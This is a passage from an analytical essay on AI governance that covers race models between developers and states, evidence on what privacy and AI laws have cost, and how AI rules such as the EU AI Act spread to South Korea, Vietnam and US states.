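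Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety without a government requiring it. At intermediate risks, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and keeping pace with safety would raise them by 5%. Both would be better off keeping pace with safety if racing adds a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. But each would still be tempted to pull ahead alone for a larger profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

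They find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous, but teams in their model run a single race and cannot respond to each other once it is under way. Learning that a rival is close therefore gives the leader a reason to cut corners. When the race is ongoing, firms can hold back more safely if they can see a rival speed up.

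Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played as companies in such a race online. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps a round instead of one and earned more immediately. But a player who won or tied could still lose everything. That risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

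The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks. These patterns come from unplanned analyses and do not prove that one player's move caused the next. If governments behave similarly, they may react more to a rival loosening its rules than to estimates of the danger.

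In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a cautious country could keep its lead. In the model, one country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which at first provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but they suggest that a cautious leader loses the least ground when its rivals depend on its discoveries.

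In the same model, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the danger to the world. They slow the leader late in the race, when AI is very capable and the follower, which knows less about safety, can catch up.

### How states differ from racing developers

A government sets rules for several developers who also compete with each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three competing laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under the common rule that suits them best, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 4.1%. The chance falls much less if only one laboratory slows down.

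A national law can hold all of a country's laboratories to the same rule, but it does not bind laboratories abroad. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. A country with many rival laboratories may therefore need a law more than a country with one dominant laboratory, even if both face the same foreign competition.

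Slower research also delays progress less than one might expect. In Gan's model of the three laboratories, cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22.1. The delay is short because the cut slows research by only about 30% and computing power keeps doubling every six months.

It matters even more whether a rule causes a single delay or slows progress permanently. Suppose a country tests every new model for a month before release, while its developers continue training the next one. After ten years, it is still only one month behind where it would have been. A rule that slows progress by 5% leaves the country three months behind after five years and six months behind after ten. Selection by growth depends mainly on losses that accumulate. Tests before release could cause such losses if developers also had to wait before using a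 new model in their own research, as the SAFE AI Act would require.

In the race models, the winner's advantage is also large and final. In the example from Han and colleagues, a safe developer gets nothing even if its unsafe rival suffers a disaster. Countries usually survive a rival's setback and can gain from it. If a developer that avoids disaster instead takes the whole prize when its rival suffers one, safe development spreads when the risk is above about 59%, compared with 78% before. Safe development is better for the developers as a group when the risk is above about 58%, compared with 33% before. This almost eliminates the range of risk in which imitation spreads unsafe development even though it leaves the developers worse off.

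This change assumes that a disaster harms only the country that caused it. If it harms everyone, survivors have little to gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, out of self-interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1, a pause 0 and a catastrophe $-C$, a state that is certain to win expects to gain $0.85-0.15C$ by racing, so it does better to pause when $C$ is above about 5.7. A state with a smaller chance of winning has less to gain from racing, but it may race anyway if it fears domination by the winner.

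In most of these models, safety also does not attract customers. A country whose AI is reliable might sell more of it or use it more widely, which could make up for some or all of the ground lost through caution.

### Two measures of national success

A country can succeed in AI by building the most capable models or by using AI widely across its economy. One can measure the first by how many months its best model leads the best foreign one, and the second by the share of firms and workers using AI and what they produce with it.

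Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to show that a country can be the first to use a technology and still gain less from it than another country. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But Russia had a weak electrical industry and took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, so its forces gained less from electricity than Britain's did. Wide use requires engineers, suppliers and infrastructure, which an early breakthrough does not provide.

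Ding (2023) applied this distinction to China and the United States in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that reflect new discoveries and those that reflect how well a country spreads technology. The table gives each country's average world rank, where lower is better.

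| | Discovering technology | Spreading technology |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

The United States and China differed much more in their use of technology than in discovery. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. These figures show that the gap in use can differ from the gap in discovery, but they predate the spread of generative AI and so don't show where the countries stand now.

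A safety rule can affect a country's progress at the frontier and its use of AI differently. Requiring a month of tests before the release of a frontier model sets a country back a month at the frontier, but may hardly affect a factory that takes two years to reorganise its work around AI. A slow approval procedure for AI in hospitals doesn't affect frontier research but can hold back use for years. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding lists regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills among the reasons why China uses AI less than its research would suggest.

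Governments that want military or scientific leadership will track the most advanced AI systems, while those that want economic growth have more reason to track how widely AI is used. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same rule has succeeded.

### What privacy and AI rules have cost

Europe's data protection law has provided some of the best measurements, because it affected some industries more than others. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared financing rounds from 2014 to 2019 in data-heavy and other industries in Europe and the United States. In Europe's data-heavy industries, the number of rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

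NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the research, reports that after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number of European venture deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals. The amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. New companies and those that relied on data lost most. European investors did not significantly reduce their deals, and the American decline shrank over time. Americans also joined more deals alongside European investors, who knew the local rules.

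A relative fall can exaggerate the absolute loss. If Europe and America each have 100 deals and five move from Europe to America, Europe has lost 5% of its deals, but its number of deals has fallen by 9.5% relative to America's. Selection between countries depends on the relative change, so Europe does seem to have lost some ground because of the privacy law. But the law can explain only a small part of the gap in venture capital. Europe already had much less than America, with yearly investment of about 0.2% of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7%.

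The evidence on Europe's AI Act is less clear. After the Commission proposed it in 2021, Europeans founded fewer AI companies relative to Americans, but there was no lasting change in approvals of AI medical devices. The comparison of new companies includes the start of the generative AI boom, which was centred in the United States and might have widened the gap even without the Act.

According to a survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. Removing a feature hurts the developer, but the feature might have leaked customers' data. The number of removed features is therefore weak evidence of whether a country lost ground overall.

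### Whether assurance increases use

Safety rules might help a country's AI industry if they persuade hesitant customers to buy. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 10 from each hospital that buys its product, and 40% of hospitals buy it. Required tests reduce the profit to 9 per hospital. The developer gains from the rule if more than 44.4% of hospitals then buy the product. This calculation leaves out any benefit to patients.

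This works only if customers can tell a good regulator from a bad one. In the model of users, developers and regulators in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulation was effective and development was safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. If users trust every product or none, developers have no commercial reason to be safe, because safety doesn't attract customers.

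Users can also judge developers directly. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models people who use the same AI system repeatedly. They can always adopt it, always refuse it, or decide based on its past behaviour, checking its output more or less often. Good behaviour can then earn trust without a law. But checking takes time, and it works better for frequent small errors than for rare disasters. A regulator can add more where a single failure would do serious harm, as in a hospital or a power grid.

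These models identify conditions under which assurance would increase use, but they do not measure its effect. The losses from regulation are easier to count than the gains, because company records show delayed products and lost investment but not which customers trusted a product because of a law. The accidents that a rule prevents are also missing from the evidence, so caution looks more damaging than it is.

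### China's rules and its models

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, longer than any of its main rivals, and it makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index.

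The size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. All these figures are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, since they compare open models with closed ones, and companies in both countries may have better models that they have not released.

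In 2023, Ding told the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind American ones. He also argued that American regulation would not let China race ahead. The American lead is now only a few months, so the United States has less room for delay at the frontier than it seemed to have then. Ding's argument about wide use does not depend on the size of that lead.

China came closer to the frontier while its rules were in force. This counts against the claim that binding rules of any kind keep a country far behind. It does not prove that the rules did nothing to slow China, because many other factors affected its progress.

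American export controls limited the supply of advanced chips. In 2023, Ding and a colleague found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. The controls may also have encouraged open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that scarce computing power and doubts about access to closed foreign models may have increased the value of AI that companies could run and adapt themselves. If so, China's lead in open models could be partly a result of American policy rather than of its own rules.

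China also has many engineers and a large home market, and its developers can learn from published American research. American developers have more capital and computing power. Suppose weaker chips put China six months behind, engineers and borrowed methods make up four months, and the rules add a delay of one month. The gap is then three months. It would also be three months if the chips put China eight months behind, the engineers and methods made up four, and the rules made up one. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the rules slowed China down or helped it.

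The effect of caution also depends on the kind of rule. China's assessments apply to services for the public and focus on forbidden content, so they may place little burden on laboratory research. A rule that made developers wait before training or using a stronger model could burden that research much more.

### How to measure the cost of caution

Jin and colleagues' method could work for AI. Researchers would need a country that adopts a safety rule, a similar country that does not, and some developers in each that the rule exempts or would exempt, for example because they are too small. They could then measure how long each developer takes to release a finished model, before and after the rule. If $\Delta$ is the change in that delay, the cost of the rule is

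$$(\Delta_{A,\text{large}}-\Delta_{A,\text{small}})-(\Delta_{B,\text{large}}-\Delta_{B,\text{small}})$$

Suppose the delay in country A, which has the rule, grows by 2 months for large developers and half a month for small ones. In country B, it grows by 1 month for large developers and half a month for small ones. The gap between large and small developers therefore grows by 1.5 months in A and 0.5 months in B, so the rule added $1.5-0.5$, or one month, to large developers' delay. Comparing only large developers in A before and after the rule would have given two months, because their releases were also slowing for other reasons.

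The effect of caution on frontier AI is hard to measure by comparing countries, because there are few large developers and most of them sell in several countries. If a European rule requires a developer to test a model, and the developer then releases it everywhere on the same day, the rule delays the American release too, and a comparison of the two regions misses the delay. Small developers may also build on the large developers' models, so a delay for one group can spread to the other.

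The American government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 offer another test. Researchers could compare these companies' sales and later releases with those of developers whose models remained available. But the government seems to have chosen unusually capable models, whose developers might have pulled ahead anyway.

Either test would have to track use as well as release dates, and run for several years to show whether the country stays one month behind or falls further behind with each new model. Measuring the effect on accidents would take even longer. If strict rules cut the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, ten countries with strict rules would have, on average, only one fewer serious accident over ten years than ten countries with lax rules.

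## Have AI rules followed departing developers or admired states?

Governments often change their AI rules before anyone has measured what they lose by being cautious. They may loosen a rule because developers leave or threaten to, or adopt one because they admire the country that wrote it. Between 2023 and December 2026, companies withheld products from Europe, warned that they might leave and built data centres abroad. In the same years, several parliaments in Asia and Latin America passed or debated laws that resemble the EU's AI Act.

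### How to tell the two apart

A law's text seldom shows why a parliament passed it, but other evidence can help.

| Evidence | If governments respond to departing developers | If governments copy successful countries |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rules loosen soon after firms leave or threaten to | A rule spreads after its results become visible |
| Legal text | Rules get lighter, in any wording | Distinctive wording or structure reappears |
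| Lawmakers' reasons | Keeping or attracting firms | The other country's results |
| Foreign market | Countries whose customers firms can do without give way first | Countries copy whether or not they sell much to the country they copy |
| Firms' conduct | Some firms move, or could do so cheaply | Firms need not move |

Shared wording is easy to find, but it can be misleading evidence that one government copied another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists on which governments record their own AI systems, notes that such documents may look alike because officials face similar problems or have few terms for describing AI.

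Two texts may also have a common source. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counted the exact phrases of five, eight and ten words shared by guidance documents on AI in schools. In one example, passages in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance match a template from TeachAI, an initiative that advises schools. Someone who compared only the two states might conclude that one had copied the other. AI laws raise the same problem, because many, including the EU's, define an AI system in words that come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

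### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have kept several AI products out of Europe or delayed them.

| Product | What the developer did | Main legal issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 | Data protection | It returned after four weeks with new privacy controls |
| Google's Bard | Google left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 | Data protection | It arrived in July 2023 |
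| Meta's AI assistant | Meta shelved its European launch in June 2024 | Data protection | A limited version arrived in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold it back | Competition rules for large platforms | It reached European iPhones in April 2025 |
| Meta's models for images and text | Meta withheld them from July 2024 | Regulation that Meta called unpredictable | The licence for its 2025 models still excluded European companies |

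These disputes mostly concerned older laws on data and competition. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet begun. Four of the five products arrived within ten months, so Europeans went without them for some months but not permanently.

A developer that withholds a product gives up European customers, but its laboratories and staff stay where they are. The pressure on the government therefore comes from users and businesses that want the product. In Italy, OpenAI changed more than the government did, adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. At EU level the pressure may have had more effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending data protection law to make clear that developers can claim a "legitimate interest" in training AI on personal data. Meta had long complained that the law was unclear on this point, although European developers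 stood to benefit as well.

The AI Act itself may give developers less reason to withhold products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Producing two sets of documents costs little once the model exists, so on this view the Act drives few products away.

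### Threats and relocations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. The company had also lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act did not classify them that way. OpenAI got part of what it wanted without leaving, but other developers and several European governments had asked for much the same.

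California had a similar dispute the following year over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI warned in a letter that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed the state's present law on frontier models, which requires less of developers, so the threat of departures may have helped to weaken regulation but did not prevent it.

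Some AI companies have changed countries. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, and Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Both left a country with binding rules on generative AI, but the moves also brought them closer to American customers and investors, and the United States had restricted American investment in Chinese AI. China did not loosen its AI rules in response. After Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, the Commerce Ministry began to examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on exports and foreign investment, and such reviews could make it harder for other developers to leave.

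Developers have also placed data centres abroad, but electricity and capital explain these choices at least as well as AI rules do. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which has abundant energy and a government eager to invest. Two months later OpenAI announced a site in northern Norway, citing the region's hydropower and cool climate. Norway is outside the EU but is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy. Strict rules therefore did not deter OpenAI from building there. Developers that rule out a country before announcing anything leave little public trace, so they are harder to count.

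### Why the EU delayed its AI Act

The largest change to any AI law in this period was the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused but proposed a delay four months later. Parliament approved the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. The high-risk rules had been due to apply on 2 August.

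Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

Some delay was hard to avoid because technical standards were not ready. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it meets harmonised standards, which set out the law's requirements in practical terms. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025. The bodies missed both deadlines. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

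The length of the delay also fits this explanation. The original plan gave companies 16 months between the delivery of the standards and the start of the rules. The new date would have given them 14 months if all the standards had arrived with the first one in October 2026.

But missing standards alone cannot explain the delay. The Commission had proposed that the rules start soon after the standards were ready, and by the dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, so the rules will wait until then even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, and they also give companies the longest delay the Commission's proposal allowed.

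Competitiveness was a concern throughout the debate over amending the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, gives the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. The amendment also made the Act stricter in places. It banned apps that create fake nude images of real people and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. If the EU had been desperate to keep its AI companies, it would probably have cut more.

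The United States also pressed for lighter rules. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the Act, and that a presidential order of February 2025 described plans for tariffs in response to foreign measures that harm American companies. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, attributes the Commission's early interest in a pause to this pressure and to similar demands from European companies and politicians.

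The EU's duties for frontier developers, most of which are American, took effect on schedule, as did the Commission's power to enforce them with fines. This suggests that American pressure was not decisive in delaying the high-risk rules. However, the EU did drop the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that had not signed it, which suits a developer such as Meta. American companies also sell hiring software and other products covered by the high-risk rules, so their government's lobbying may still have contributed to the delay.

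The Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI liability directive is harder to explain. The Commission announced it in February 2025, within days of Vice President Vance's speech in Paris attacking AI regulation, and the timing suggests American influence. But the Commission's official reason was that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree, and according to Kraus, France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election.

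### What other countries took from the AI Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, five months after the EU published its own law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that both laws regulate companies abroad if their AI affects people at home, place most duties on AI used in sensitive areas, and require human supervision of those systems. Both list hiring, loans, education and criminal investigation as sensitive areas.

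Among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU and Korea regulate a model because of its capabilities or because the government designates it. The others describe the kinds of AI their rules cover. The unusual design that the EU and Korea share is better evidence of copying than the general idea of regulating by risk.

Korea left out the EU's list of banned practices and its compulsory assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. Only six of the Korean law's 43 articles place duties on businesses, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, and most of the rest support the industry. Korea set its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, as Min notes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. President Biden's 2023 order had also used 10²⁶. Korea may therefore have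 combined a European structure with an American threshold that the United States had already abandoned.

Min also quotes official documents saying that postponing fines should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Korea's lawmakers seem to have wanted a recognisable AI law that would not slow their own companies. It is less certain whether they took it from Europe. MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* describes the EU Act as a partial inspiration, while an article in Network Law Review argues that more evidence is needed to settle the question.

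The link is clearer in Vietnam. In late August 2025, the government told its science ministry to draft an AI law, and according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the ministry published a draft about a month later. Working that fast gave the ministry good reason to start from someone else's text. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, one of 34 it passed that day.

Under the OECD's definition, AI systems vary in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The EU changed this to "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the same five words appear in the English translation of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The translator might have borrowed the phrase from the EU Act, but the law also shares much of the Act's structure. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*,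 says that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU.

| In the EU's AI Act | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Several levels of risk | One class of "high-impact" AI, with separate duties for generative AI | High, medium and low risk |
| Banned practices, including manipulation and social scoring | None | Manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people, but not social scoring |
| Assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale | Voluntary certification | Kept; an outside body must assess some systems, and providers may assess the rest |
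| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Kept | Kept |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Kept | Kept |

Vietnam added a fund for AI development and vouchers that help local businesses pay for computing power. Its law also leaves much more to the government. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* counts 17 of 35 articles that let the government fill in details later, which makes the rules easy to tighten or relax. The paper suggests that Vietnam wanted to remain a credible trade partner for the EU and to compete with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for technology investment. If so, Vietnam adopted a regulatory law partly to attract companies, whereas in a simple race to the bottom it would have loosened regulation to attract them. A clear law can make investors more confident, especially if the government can exempt them from its more demanding requirements.

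Kazakhstan kept more of the EU's prohibitions. Its AI law, signed in November 2025, sorts AI systems by risk and restricts social scoring and manipulative AI. Peru has also passed AI laws modelled on the European approach, but CEPA doubts Peru has the regulators to enforce them.

Elsewhere, imitation has stalled. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based AI bill after lawmakers, under pressure from industry, had weakened some of its rules for high-risk systems. The bill had not become law by the end of July 2026. Canada's bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted compulsory duties for AI providers but enacted none. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025) found comprehensive AI laws in only three of 14 jurisdictions.

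None of these governments could have learned much from the AI Act's results, because the first bans took effect only in February 2025 and the high-risk rules have yet to apply. The governments copied a detailed text from an experienced regulator with a large market, not the rules of a country that leads in AI. Crum expects regulators to keep borrowing only what suits them, and the Korean and Vietnamese laws fit that prediction well.

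### Safety institutes and American state laws

AI safety institutes spread faster than any of these laws. In early 2023, Britain committed £100 million to a team for studying advanced models, and that November it turned the team into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan opened one in February 2024. Canada and South Korea followed, and by the end of the year an international network linked the institutes. Japan could not have judged in three months whether the British institute had made AI safer. Governments were following respected peers, and summits in Britain and South Korea gave them occasions to make announcements.

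The institutes were also easy to copy because they imposed no requirements on companies. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their results. Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did, so it was not copying the American change. The network, too, now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

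In the United States, New York's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in June 2025. After California passed its own law in September, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's bill closer to it. She signed the bill in December, saying it built on California's framework to create a common benchmark. Illinois added a third law in July 2026, which also requires independent audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with the same scope, definitions and core duties.

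New York signed its law before California's took effect, so its lawmakers had no proven results to copy. But they knew that California, which had the most to lose if AI developers left, had accepted these rules. Matching them also gave developers less reason to complain, because they could use much of the same paperwork in both states. The states' example also reached the federal level, where the draft Great American AI Act would have made much of their approach national.

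Pressure from Washington worked in the other direction. Trump's December 2025 order threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Those states were responding to a more powerful government, whether or not they admired its success in AI.

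There is less evidence that countries copy China. Its labelling rules for synthetic images and video took effect in January 2023, before the EU adopted its own, so either set could have inspired later labelling laws. But Vietnam requires marks in a "machine-readable format", a phrase the EU Act also uses. Vietnam's ban on fake content that endangers national security is closer to Chinese priorities, though Vietnam already had a strict cybersecurity law.

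The influence of American deregulation is even harder to trace. A government that decides not to pass a law leaves no text to compare, so researchers have to rely on timing and stated reasons. Britain delayed its AI bill and Japan passed a law without penalties while the Trump administration was attacking regulation. But France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when Biden was still president.

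### Studies of many countries

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so some researchers have compared many countries. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for AI strategies from 205 states and territories and found that 95 countries had one. They read 74 national strategies in English and recorded which goals, methods and principles each contained.

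| Element of the strategy | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 of the strategies focused on laws and regulation. Countries have thus become much more alike in their ambitions than in their plans to restrain AI. But similarity is a poor measure of influence. If countries include an element independently, each with probability $p$, the chance that two of them make the same choice is

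$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For research support, $p$ is 71/74, so two governments choosing independently would agree about 92% of the time. For human rights, where $p$ is 23/74, they would still agree 57% of the time. To show copying, the study would need to find that countries with close ties agree more often than these rates.

Schwab and colleagues searched for provisions on general-purpose AI, in force or proposed by the end of July 2026, in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They also recorded where such provisions were missing and asked local experts to check the results. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, banned uses and reporting of serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a model developer to test its model.

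This pattern suggests that governments adopt the topics of foreign rules more readily than the duties they impose. Governments may fear losing developers, but they may also lack inspectors, or a small country may struggle to control a company based in California. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exaggerate the EU's influence, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act.

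LLM developers' privacy policies show little influence from the EU's AI Act so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the vocabulary of Europe's data protection law, but only Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act. One would not expect most of the Act's duties to appear in privacy policies, so this is weak evidence against its wider influence.

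These studies measure similarity but do not test its cause. A stronger test would follow the method researchers used for investment treaties. It would measure whether a country became more likely to adopt a rule in a given year after its economic competitors adopted it, after countries with the rule did well in AI, or as its trade with those countries grew. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, is investigating how AI policies spread and why some countries turn broad principles into concrete commitments.

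### Counting the cases

The next table lists the main completed changes discussed here, excluding bills that have not passed. "Perhaps" marks an explanation that fits the timing or the stated reasons but has a strong alternative.

| Change | Keeping or attracting industry | Copying another government | Market access or outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California vetoes SB 1047 | Perhaps | | |
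| EU withdraws its AI liability directive | Perhaps | | Perhaps |
| EU delays its high-risk rules | Yes | | Perhaps |
| South Korea's AI law | Yes | Yes | |
| Vietnam's AI law | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Kazakhstan's AI law | | Yes | |
| Peru's AI laws | | Yes | |
| Spread of AI safety institutes | | Yes | |
| New York's frontier law | | Yes | |
| Illinois's frontier law | | Yes | |
| Colorado, Utah and Texas narrow their laws | | | Yes |
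| **Total, including "perhaps"** | **5** | **7** | **4** |

Four of the 11 changes fit more than one explanation, and the totals depend on how one groups the cases. For example, counting each safety institute separately would add several cases to the copying column.

None of the five changes in the first column followed the departure of a leading developer. Governments acted on warnings or on a general wish to help their industries. In all seven cases of copying, the original rule or institute was still too new for others to know whether it worked.

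## Does national success favour rules that protect everyone?

Even if governments copied only rules that had clearly helped other countries, the rules that spread would be those that benefited the countries that had them, whether or not they benefited the world. AI can harm countries that had no part in building it, and a country gains no advantage over its rivals by protecting them from that harm.

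### When a country benefits and still falls behind

Suppose a safeguard costs a country 3 units and prevents accidents that would have cost it 2. It also saves 12 other countries 0.5 each, or 6 in total. The table compares this safeguard with one that saves the country itself 4.

| | Saves the country 2 | Saves the country 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The country with the safeguard | −1 | +1 |
| Each of the 12 others | +0.5 | +0.5 |
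| All 13 together | +5 | +7 |
| The country's gain on each of the others | −1.5 | +0.5 |

If all 13 countries adopted the first safeguard, each would be better off by 5. But a country that adopts it alone ends up behind all the others, so growth and imitation would both make it rarer. The second safeguard puts a country that adopts it slightly ahead of the others, so rivalry would make it more common.

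The number of rivals also matters. If the whole saving of 6 went to a single rival, a country with the second safeguard would gain 1 while its rival gained 6. In general, let $c$ be the cost, $d$ the saving at home and $g$ the saving that $n$ other countries share equally. The country gains ground only if

$$d-c>\frac{g}{n}$$

With $c=3$ and $g=6$, the saving at home must exceed 3.5 when there are 12 others, but 9 when there is only one other. Selection is therefore less favourable to shared safeguards if the United States and China judge their success mainly against each other.

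When a danger threatens all countries equally, a safeguard saves every other country as much as it saves the country that pays for it. Then $g/n$ equals $d$, and the condition becomes $-c>0$, which is never true. If a safeguard costs a country 3 and saves every country 100, the country that adopts it is 97 better off but 3 behind its rivals. A government that cares about its own citizens would adopt the safeguard even if no other country did, but selection on relative success would work against it, however great the danger.

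### Sorting AI safeguards

National success is most likely to favour rules that make AI reliable. Hospitals, factories and customers at home receive much of the benefit, and foreign customers pay for what they receive. The cost may also be small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws could add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with these laws.

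Rivalry favours securing model weights even more strongly, because a stolen model helps the rival that steals it. Suppose security costs a country 3 units, saves it 2 and denies its only rival a stolen model worth 4. The country is 1 unit worse off but gains 3 relative to the rival. This applies mainly to countries with secret models, because developers that publish their weights, as many Chinese companies do, have less to guard.

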